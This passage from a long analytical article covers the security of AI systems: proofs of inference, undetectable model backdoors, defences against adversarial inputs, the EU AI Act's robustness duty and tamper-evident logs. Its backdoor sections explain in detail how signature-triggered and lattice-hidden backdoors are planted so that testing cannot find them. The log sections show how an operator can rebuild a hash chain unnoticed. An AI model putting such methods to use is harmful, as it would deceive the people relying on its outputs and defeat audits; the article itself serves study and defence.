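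Numerical differences between machines make the results harder to act on. Suppose an auditor rechecks 10,000 answers a day. If these differences cause an exact comparison to fail for one honest answer in 100, the auditor gets about 100 false alarms a day. A real attack could go unnoticed among them, and Cankaya warns that a cheat could dismiss a real mismatch as a malfunction. Allowing small differences reduces the false alarms but also makes some tampering harder to detect. Changing "100" to "900" would probably stand out if the model was almost certain of "100", but a swap between two equally likely words might not.

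A provider can also generate proofs for only a sample of answers. Song's prototype takes roughly 103 times as long to prove an answer from a small model as to generate it, so proving 1 per cent of answers would about double the computing time. The probabilities above also apply to this sampling.

Another economy is to check random parts of a single answer's calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals a few on request. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a full proof. Song combines sampling with zero knowledge. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability

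(1 − σ)^k.

With σ = 0.5, 105 checks miss it with probability 2^−105. Even a provider that could try 2^64 times would succeed with probability at most 2^−41. These settings are meant to catch a swapped model, which makes nearly all of the calculation wrong. Song acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to catch a small change to the answer's tokens, and changing 100 to 900 may alter only one token.

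### The Fiat–Shamir attack

A full proof avoids the gaps in sampling, but its soundness depends on a challenge that the prover cannot predict. In an interactive proof, the customer sends the challenge after receiving the prover's commitment. Most systems need proofs that anyone can check later, so they use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover computes the challenge with a hash function:

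challenge = H(statement ‖ messages so far)

If the prover changes a message, it gets a new challenge. Security proofs usually model the hash function H as a random function, called a random oracle, but a real hash function is a short public program. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that such idealised models can lead people to trust schemes that are insecure in practice.

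Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, used this difference to break a standard scheme based on GKR, a protocol that proves a calculation layer by layer. Because the hash function is a program, the calculation being proved can contain a copy of it. They designed a calculation that works out the challenge the prover will face and uses it to make the verifier accept a false result. Earlier counterexamples had used contrived proof protocols, whereas GKR is widely studied.

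An extended form of the attack lets an attacker take any calculation and write another version that computes the same function but allows false proofs. Whether a proof is sound can therefore depend on how the calculation is written as well as on what it computes.

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, wrote in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result was exciting in theory, but he did not expect it to lead to practical attacks because the calculations were still highly contrived. He also accepted that it rules out a general proof of security for the Fiat-Shamir transformation.

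Sable and FlashProve-Next both use GKR with Fiat–Shamir, so the attack is relevant to the assumptions behind their figures, but it does not directly let an attacker forge their proofs. The attacker needs to design the calculation, and a Sable customer can insist on the published equations for a known model, which do not include the hash function. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs by proving that the verifier's check passed. That check includes the hash function, so the shorter proofs would need a more careful argument.

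A customer can avoid the transformation by choosing the challenges, but the resulting proof would convince only that customer, because others could not tell whether the provider had known the challenges in advance.

Software errors are a separate risk. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Their fast verifier agreed with the Lean one on every test proof, which is good evidence that the two verifiers match but does not guarantee it.

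### True proofs of harmful answers

Suppose none of these weaknesses exists, and B's invoice again contains the hidden request for 900. If the model answers "pay 900 to B", the company's check still passes, because x includes the hidden text and the statement y = f(W, x) is therefore true.

The committed model may also be a poor one. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to weights that fill a large model's published structure but do almost no useful computation. The proofs still verify, because every answer comes from the committed weights. The customer therefore needs independent evidence that the commitment belongs to the model they chose. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment and check that it matches. Otherwise, the customer has to rely on the provider or on an evaluator who has tested the model behind that commitment.

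If an intruder alters the weights before the provider commits to them, every later proof will correctly verify the altered model's answers. Even if the provider commits to exactly the weights the developer trained, someone may have planted a backdoor in them during training.

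## Model backdoors that efficient tests cannot detect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on inputs that the attacker who planted it knows how to make. An attacker who plants one before the publisher signs the model does not need to forge a signature, because the publisher's genuine signature will cover the backdoored weights.

### What a signature on model weights covers

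The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has a specification for signing models. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The publisher computes a digest of each file and signs the whole list:

σ = Sign(H(file₁) ‖ H(file₂) ‖ … ‖ H(fileₙ), K)

The user recomputes the digests and checks the signature. The check fails if an attacker has replaced the weights on a download site or combined genuine weights with an altered tokenizer. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the files change hands at least once.

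NVIDIA signs each version of its models in this format. IBM also tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature came from a particular IBM identity, because an attacker could sign an altered model under another name.

The signed list can also include datasets. The signature then shows which dataset files the publisher signed, but not that the publisher trained the model on them. Google (2025) calls checking a model's integrity and provenance a first step towards trusting it, and describes models as an "uninspectable collection of weights".

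### A backdoor that opens with a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on applications the company has never seen. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

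The bank authorised the company to train the model but not to plant a backdoor in it. An intruder on the company's machines could plant the same backdoor without the company knowing.

The attacker starts with an honestly trained classifier h and a key pair for digital signatures. They treat each application as two parts, the substance m and some minor details z, and add a check to the model:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature on m

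h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

The model contains only the public key. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs m with the private key and replaces z with the signature.

Suppose the bank had an efficient test that could find an application on which h̃ and h give different answers. They differ only where z is a valid signature on m, so the test would have forged a signature by producing a valid one without the private key. If forging signatures is infeasible, then so is finding such an application. The argument covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has invented yet. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

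Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the backdoored model is as accurate as the original. Even an investigator who has collected many doctored applications cannot make a new one, because seeing valid signatures does not let anyone forge another.

The theorem applies to every training method for classifiers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography needs the same assumption. Any classifier can therefore have a backdoored version that behaves identically in tests, but the theorem is not evidence that a particular classifier in use has been replaced. It also does not cover models that write text, although the forgery argument does not depend on the number of possible answers and would probably carry over. An operator therefore cannot rule out a carefully hidden backdoor from good test results,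 though tests may still find a carelessly hidden one.

Robustness tests, which check whether small changes to an input change the answer, fail in the same way. If h is perfectly robust, h̃ passes the same tests, yet the attacker can change h̃'s answer for any application.

A backdoor that is undetectable in theory might be detectable in a real network, because signature schemes work on bits while neural networks calculate with real numbers. Schneier, in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, quotes research that broke natural neural-network versions of block ciphers, a type of encryption, by entering numbers other than 0 and 1. The research did not attack signature checks, but a carelessly built check might have a similar weakness that a tester could find.

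### Inspecting the weights

A bank that has the model file can also inspect it. Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the added check in the construction above. An inspector who recognised a signature verifier inside a loan model would have good reason to reject the model, even if they could not trigger the backdoor. Recognising it might be hard, since some signature checks fit into a neural network only four layers deep, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that an inspection would miss this backdoor.

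They do prove it for two much simpler kinds of network. One uses a method called random Fourier features and has a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker tampers only with the random-number generator. The gᵢ it produces look random, but they share a hidden pattern. When the attacker adds a secret key to the input x, this pattern shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

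An inspector with all the weights and the training data may still be unable to tell the doctored gᵢ from honestly generated ones. Doing so efficiently would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker also needs to change only about d^ε of the d numbers in an application, where ε can be any fixed positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is about 10 numbers, ignoring constant factors.

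The other network also has one hidden layer but replaces the cosine with another function, and its proof depends on a different hardness assumption. Both constructions have a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. In the cosine network, for example, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves.

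Practical networks usually have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture in April, still describes backdoors that survive inspection as possible for "a limited class of models". The theorems leave open whether a good enough inspection could find every backdoor in a large language model.

### Retraining the model or proving how it was trained

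Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training by the bank may not damage the backdoor. Any neural network has an equivalent, one layer deeper and of similar size, that gradient descent cannot change. Gradient descent, the standard training method, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. The equivalent network has enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight has no effect on its answers, so gradient descent leaves every weight as it is.

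This theorem describes a property that an attacker could build into any network but that ordinary networks lack. A bank would also notice if its training had no effect. An attacker might avoid that by protecting only the hidden check from training, and most natural versions of the signature backdoor resist gradient descent.

Alternatively, the bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran an agreed training program on agreed data. This is like a proof of inference, but for training. It would expose an added signature check, because the agreed program would not have produced one. It would not expose the doctored random numbers unless it also covered them, for instance because the bank had supplied them. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this approach suits a bank that is buying only computing power. A bank that is also paying for the company's expertise may have no agreed program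 to check against.

Alam and Saalmann note that these proofs still need practical work before they are efficient enough for large models. A proof of training also cannot establish that the data were trustworthy. If an outsider has planted misleading examples in the agreed dataset, a company that trains on it faithfully can still produce a valid proof.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences treat every model as if it might have a backdoor. One of them, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has size σ and a share p of noisy copies gives that answer, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance

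R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, R is about 1.28. The guarantee holds for any classifier with two answers, but it is a guarantee of stability and not of correctness. An attacker can plant a backdoor that needs a change larger than R. They can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere around one chosen input, in which case the smoothed answer is stable and wrong.

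*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that avoids inputs near the suspect one. It builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator gets 15 per cent of sums wrong, scattered at random, and someone needs 37 + 48. They pick a random number, say 20, and ask for 37 + 20, then 48 − 20, then the sum of the two results, which is 57 + 28 = 85. Each of the three steps goes wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so the procedure fails at most about 45 per cent of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which sums the calculator gets wrong.

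The same trick works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the right credit limit for an applicant with score x is 3x + 10, and a backdoor makes the model return 900 for a score of 50, where the right limit is 160. The defender picks a random step, say 7, and asks the model about scores of 57 and 64 instead. It returns 181 and 202. Because the right answers lie on a straight line, the limit at 50 must be

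2 × 181 − 202 = 160.

The attacker cannot prepare for these questions because they look like random ordinary inputs. Corrupting the answers to enough of them to matter would make the model inaccurate overall, which the bank would notice when it tested the model on trusted data.

If the rule is a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points on a line through the suspect input. In the textbook version that Alam and Saalmann describe, the model can be wrong on up to 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs and still be right on all of the chosen points at least two-thirds of the time. *Oblivious Defense* extends the method to real-valued inputs and imperfect labels. The main difficulty is choosing points that each look like an ordinary input and all lie on the same line.

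For every sufficiently accurate model, the corrected answer is almost the same as one that a procedure without access to the suspect model would have given, so the attacker has almost no influence over it. The answer can still be wrong, because the defence promises only good accuracy on average. The defence must also use far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could train one instead.

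The theorems cover every such model, however malicious its maker, but only a narrow range of tasks. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The method produces an entire clean model for the Fourier-heavy class, but corrects one answer at a time for the other two. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that any secure method of this kind requires assumptions about the data.

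A lender whose rule is close to linear could use this defence. Operators of language models have no comparable option yet, because nobody knows how to replace "should I pay this invoice?" with several random questions whose answers combine into the right one. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would allow this.

### Detecting a hostile input or answering it correctly

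An attacker can still design inputs that make an honestly trained model fail. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether a defender must recognise such inputs to handle them. They assume an honest trainer, so their results do not cover backdoored models.

In their setting, the trainer publishes a model f, and the attacker studies it and sends an input x. The defender then responds in one of two ways:

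- **Defence by detection:** the defender either flags x as suspicious or lets the model's answer f(x) stand. It succeeds if, against every efficient attacker, f(x) is almost always correct whenever the defender has not flagged x.
- **Defence by mitigation:** the defender either flags x or gives an answer y of its own. It succeeds if y is almost always correct whenever the defender has not flagged x.

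Both kinds of defender must let almost all ordinary inputs through, so neither can flag everything. For the invoice agent, detection would mean noticing the hidden request for 900, and mitigation would mean paying 100 whether or not anyone noticed the request.

Detection always makes mitigation possible, because the defender can return f(x) together with the detector's flag. For every classification task, mitigation also makes detection possible, though the error bounds become several times looser. The defender runs the mitigation method and flags the input if the method's answer y differs from f(x). Each input has only one right answer, so if y is right and f(x) is different, f(x) must be wrong. The theorem does not show that either defence exists for a given task, but it does mean that if hostile inputs to a classifier are impossible to detect, a defender with similar resources cannot reliably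 answer them correctly either.

The comparison does not work when a model generates text or other open-ended output, because two good answers to the same request usually differ. A detector that flagged every difference would flag almost every answer.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that mitigation can work where detection cannot by constructing such a task. Every input has a difficulty level k, and a correct answer is itself an input of level k + ⌊√k⌋ or higher. Each training example contains a digital signature, and an input of level k comes with a proof that k different signatures exist. Because a model cannot forge signatures, it needs about k training examples to answer an input of level k.

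Suppose the trainer uses K = 10,000 examples. The attacker gives the model an easy input, feeds its answer back in as the next input, and repeats. After roughly 200 rounds, the inputs are too hard for the model. The attacker encrypts the last one and sends it. Half of all ordinary inputs in this task also arrive encrypted, and the model can normally answer them because the encryption lets it work on data without decrypting it. The defender therefore cannot tell the attacker's input from the ordinary encrypted ones, and a detector that flagged it would have to flag ordinary inputs too.

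A defender can mitigate the attack without recognising it. The defender collects a number of new examples proportional to √K, here on the order of 100, that the published model has never used. With these, the defender can answer at slightly higher levels than the model can. The attacker obtained the hard input from the model, which cannot produce anything above about level 10,100, so the defender's answer is correct.

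The result depends on strong but widely studied cryptographic assumptions, and the task is artificial. It shows that for at least one generative task, one of the two defences can work where the other fails, but not that this happens with language models in use. It undermines the argument that a text-generating system must be indefensible if nobody can detect hostile prompts. It does not provide a way to make the invoice agent pay the right sum.

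Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a proof that any safety system, such as a filter that screens prompts before a model sees them, will always have vulnerabilities if it uses fewer computational resources than the model it protects. This is a worst-case result and does not measure how often filters fail.

### NIST's argument from Gödel's theorem

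Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, makes a broader claim. NIST's June 2026 press release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, quotes him as saying his proof shows there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof appeared in the peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

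Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts and a checker that verifies proofs about them. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, he considers the statement

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of T for one of them. Then a program could search through all blocked prompts and possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. If n is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long. It outputs x and is far shorter than a million bits, so T is false for x, which contradicts the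 proof. So for large n, the checker can never verify T for any blocked prompt, even though T is true for infinitely many of them.

This argument is sound and close to one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it does not support Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and the prompt in it is one that the policy already blocks. A filter can refuse a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that prints it.

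The theorem does not imply that every policy has a prompt that evades it. Suppose an assistant answers only ten approved questions, such as "When do you open?", and blocks everything else. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies and the checker cannot verify some true statements about those prompts, but no forbidden prompt gets through.

Few people would want an assistant that limited, and Vassilev has better support for a weaker claim about useful assistants. He argues that language is so ambiguous that attackers can always find new ways to disguise a request, and he cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. The competition results are good evidence about the agents tested, but they don't prove anything about all AI systems.

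Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which limit prompt length. In the first case of its proof, T is false for every blocked prompt, so the checker's failure to verify it is not a weakness. The second case repeats the search argument, but n can no longer grow without limit, because a program that prints a prompt never needs to be much longer than the prompt itself. The search program must contain the checker and still be shorter than n. A million tokens of text is about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits. A neural network checker with billions of weights is larger than that, so the search program can't be shorter than n and the argument no longer produces a contradiction.

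NIST's practical advice is sound even without the theorem. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. To limit the damage, an operator can also use controls that do not interpret language, such as the permission limits in Rajagopalan and Rao's design.

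## The EU AI Act's duty to resist third parties, and tamper-evident logs

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Two further sentences in the provision cover how strong the defences must be and what kinds of measures they should include. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the wording as it stood before an amendment in July 2026.

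### Which systems and attackers the duty covers

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The product route covers AI in goods such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The use route covers systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Those uses include judging individuals' creditworthiness, so the duty would cover a bank's loan classifier like the one with the hidden backdoor. It probably doesn't cover an agent that only pays suppliers' invoices, or Grok and Amazon Q in ordinary use.

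The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that built its loan system on a rented language model would therefore be responsible for the system even though it does not control the model. The Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk.

Recital 76, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, instead describes the attackers as "malicious" third parties, who may also try to compromise a system's security properties. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, bases a definition on this recital. Recitals are not strictly binding, though Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight. The difference in wording would matter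 for people like the researchers who edited Moltbook posts in a test, since they had no permission but meant no harm. Neither version seems to cover an employee who changes a system prompt without approval, because an employee is not normally a third party.

The Act does not define "vulnerability", but Article 15(5) gives special attention to AI-specific ones. Nolte and colleagues suggest counting a weakness as AI-specific if it would disappear when fixed, human-written rules replaced the model. Hidden text in an invoice meets this test, because a program that read only the amount field would ignore the text. A login page that fails open, like METR's, does not, because a stranger could get past it whatever software ran behind it. The general duty covers both weaknesses, since both are still system vulnerabilities.

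### What "appropriate" leaves to judgement

The next sentence of Article 15(5) requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but does not specify a technology. A provider could conclude that its system needs attested hardware or that ordinary access controls are enough, but would have to justify either choice.

Nolte and colleagues find some guidance elsewhere in the Act. The provider must consider the system's intended purpose and the current state of the art, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also repeat this assessment, because the system must perform consistently throughout its life. Nobody can foresee every attack, and attackers adapt to defences, so Nolte and colleagues do not read the Act as requiring complete protection.

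They also read the Act as addressing only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reading, an attacker who ran up $600,000 in charges on a hospital's account would matter less than one who altered a single diagnosis, unless the charges also took the system offline.

The wording may even set a lower standard for attacks than for accidents. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, while Article 15(5) requires only that they be resilient against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because a provider has less control over what attackers do. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft standard also lets the provider use another and explain why in its technical documentation. A provider could argue, for example, that it cannot check signatures on a rented model's answers because the model's developer does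 not sign them.

### Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control

The last sentence of Article 15(5) requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks involving AI-specific vulnerabilities. It covers manipulated training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model fail, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

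The draft standard takes each kind of attack in turn and sets out measures under all five aims. It defines detection as identifying an attack or an attempt, and control as limiting or managing the consequences over time. Suppose an outsider slips false repayment records into a lender's training data. The lender might use measures such as these:

| Aim | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Refuse training files without the data supplier's signature |
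| Detect | Compare the new model's decisions with the old model's |
| Respond | Withdraw the new model |
| Resolve | Remove the false records and retrain |
| Control | Require a person to approve large loans |

The list separates prevention from detection, so a provider that could only detect an attack afterwards would presumably have to show that prevention was not appropriate in its case. The signature check in the table would prevent this attack only if the outsider added the records after the supplier signed the files.

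### Why the duty falls on the whole system

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the proposed law by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system and not directly to its components. A model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system on its own.

This helps providers that cannot fully secure their models. A bank cannot rule out a carefully hidden backdoor by testing its loan classifier, but it can limit what the classifier may approve without human review. The report accepts that a system can comply this way if measures outside the model effectively reduce the risk. It also warns that this won't always be possible, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply at all. The provider would then have to redesign the system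 or keep it off the EU market.

Nolte and colleagues add that the provider still has to assess each component, because Article 15(5) expressly mentions training data, pre-trained components, models and inputs. The provider then combines the results to judge the whole system. This step needs care because some attacks depend on several weaknesses together. TanStack's attacker needed a shared cache, a readable token and a workflow that ran outsiders' code. An assessor who looked at each separately could have underestimated the danger.

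### New dates and an unfinished standard

No provider has to meet this duty yet. The National Law Review reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

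Providers will look to technical standards for detail. If the Commission accepts a standard as harmonised, a provider who follows it is presumed under the Act to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by 30 April 2025, but the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was released as a draft for comment only in May 2026. On the draft's cover, CEN-CENELEC warns that the text may still change and is not yet a European Standard. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, set a 15 July deadline for public comments.

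The standards bodies have tried to speed up this work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the final vote if the comment stage ends with a positive result. Comments from that stage are then held for the next version, so a gap that an engineer finds in a draft might remain in the first published edition.

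The draft covers only part of Article 15(5). It defines prompt injection, including hostile instructions hidden in documents, and has a section on threats to generative AI, but it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Stolen API keys and fail-open login pages would presumably fall under those standards, although an attacker could use either to alter a high-risk system. A provider that followed only this draft could therefore fail to examine many of the controls in the earlier cases.

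### What Article 12 requires of logs

Some vendors offer tamper-evident logs as a way to comply with the Act. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, advertises "immutable audit traces" protected by hash chains and signatures. Article 12 of the Act does not mention hash chains or signatures.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which also gives the wording before the July amendment, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must also record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require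 signatures, hashes or any other protection against tampering.

Traceability is still a good reason to protect the logs. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from May 2026, describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An attacker who edited the logs unnoticed could make it wrong. The draft has a clause on log protection, and requires logs of irreversible harm to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

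The protection need not be cryptographic, however. The European draft refers to an international draft standard on AI logging, which VDE, a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, summarises in *EU AI Act* (2025). The summary lists persistent storage, secure backups, and rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but does not mention hash chains.

### Meta-Sealing

*Meta-Sealing* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) proposed extending tamper-evident records to an AI system's whole life, from collecting data to retiring the model. At each of seven stages, software would hash and sign the relevant files and settings to create a seal. A final signature, the Meta-Seal, would cover all the stages. Krishnamoorthy promised guarantees with "mathematical rigor and computational efficiency" and presented the design as a way to comply with the AI Act.

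The evaluation mostly addressed efficiency. Krishnamoorthy applied the protocol to an image classifier, a language-processing model and a reinforcement-learning agent, and measured an overhead of 1.8 to 3.1 per cent. In a year-long case study at an unnamed financial institution, audit times fell by 62 per cent and stakeholders' confidence in AI decisions rose by 47 per cent in internal surveys. The paper does not report any attempt to tamper with a sealed record, so these results do not show whether the seals would expose an attacker.

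The sample code also falls short of the promised rigour. Anyone who can write to the seal database can overwrite a stored seal. A Meta-Seal might reveal this, but the code cannot create one until the system reaches its final stage, retirement or retraining. The code also links some seals to earlier ones by converting the earlier seals to text. As printed, the code converts a seal to its location in memory and omits its contents, so the link would not reveal a change to the earlier seal. The location would probably change after a restart, so even an unaltered record could fail the check. A programmer could fix these faults, but they show that the mathematics of hashing and signing does not guarantee that the software using it works correctly.

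### A log with three records

Suppose a lender's system refuses A's application, approves B's and refuses C's. It writes the decisions as records R₁, R₂ and R₃, and computes

h₁ = H(R₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ R₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ R₃)

Someone later changes B's entry from "approved" to "refused". The table uses invented digests of four characters to show what happens:

| Record | Original digest | Recomputed after the edit | Stored after rebuilding |
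|---|---|---|---|
| A refused | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| B approved, later changed to refused | 93ab | e804 | e804 |
| C refused | 5d20 | 1f6b | 1f6b |

If the editor changes only B's entry, an auditor who recomputes its digest gets e804, but the log still contains 93ab, so the chain is broken at the second record.

But an operator who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain, as the last column shows. That takes two hash calculations and no secret key. Rebuilding a much longer log is just as simple, since an ordinary computer can calculate a million short hashes in seconds. An auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. An agent's context chain can also be rebuilt without detection if nobody keeps a fingerprint elsewhere.

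If the lender had already sent 5d20 to an independent auditor, the rebuilt log would no longer match it. The auditor would know that someone had changed at least one of the first three records, but could not tell which from 5d20 alone. With copies of all three digests, the auditor could see that the first difference was at B's entry.

An outside copy protects only the records that existed when the lender sent it. If the lender sends a digest once a day, someone who controls the log can rewrite anything added since the last digest. Signing every record would stop an outsider without the signing key from rebuilding the chain, but not the lender, which holds the key.

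### False and missing entries

An outside fingerprint cannot correct an entry that was false when it was written. If an attacker takes over the lender's software and approves B's loan but logs a refusal, the chain will preserve the false refusal. The auditor's copy will match because nobody has edited the entry since.

The attacker could also prevent the software from logging B's application. C's record would then follow A's with no gap in the chain. Numbering the records would not reveal the omission if the software assigned each number only when it wrote a record. The lender could discover the missing decision only from independent evidence, such as a bank statement showing that B had received money.

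The draft logging standard defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". If the operator deposits a hash chain's fingerprint externally, the chain can show that the stored entries have not changed since then, but not that they are accurate or complete.

Even an accurate log may leave out why a decision went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. Many serious failures arise from how people delegate tasks and oversee them. A log might show that an employee approved B's loan without showing whether they had read the application or knew that checking it was their job.

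### What a log contributes to the Article 15(5) duty

A log can help the lender detect an attack if it records the right events and someone reads it. Suppose an attacker uses a hidden backdoor to get 20 weak loan applications approved. An analyst might notice the unusual approvals, or find them after the borrowers default. The hash chain, combined with an outside fingerprint, makes the pattern harder for the attacker to erase later, but it does not make the pattern easier to see.

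The log also helps the lender respond to and resolve the attack. The lender can use it to identify the affected loans, when the suspicious approvals began and which version of the model made them. It can then return to an earlier model and review the decisions, although it may not recover the money. If the lender has to explain itself to an authority, a digest held elsewhere is better evidence than a log that only the lender has controlled.

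Prevention and control need other measures. A cap on each loan limits the loss whether or not the software logs the loan. The lender could make its payment software wait for a log entry before releasing money, but this wouldn't stop the attacker's 20 applications, because each would have a genuine entry recording its approval. To stop those payments, the lender would need to check the applications before paying, for example by asking an employee to compare them with independent income records.
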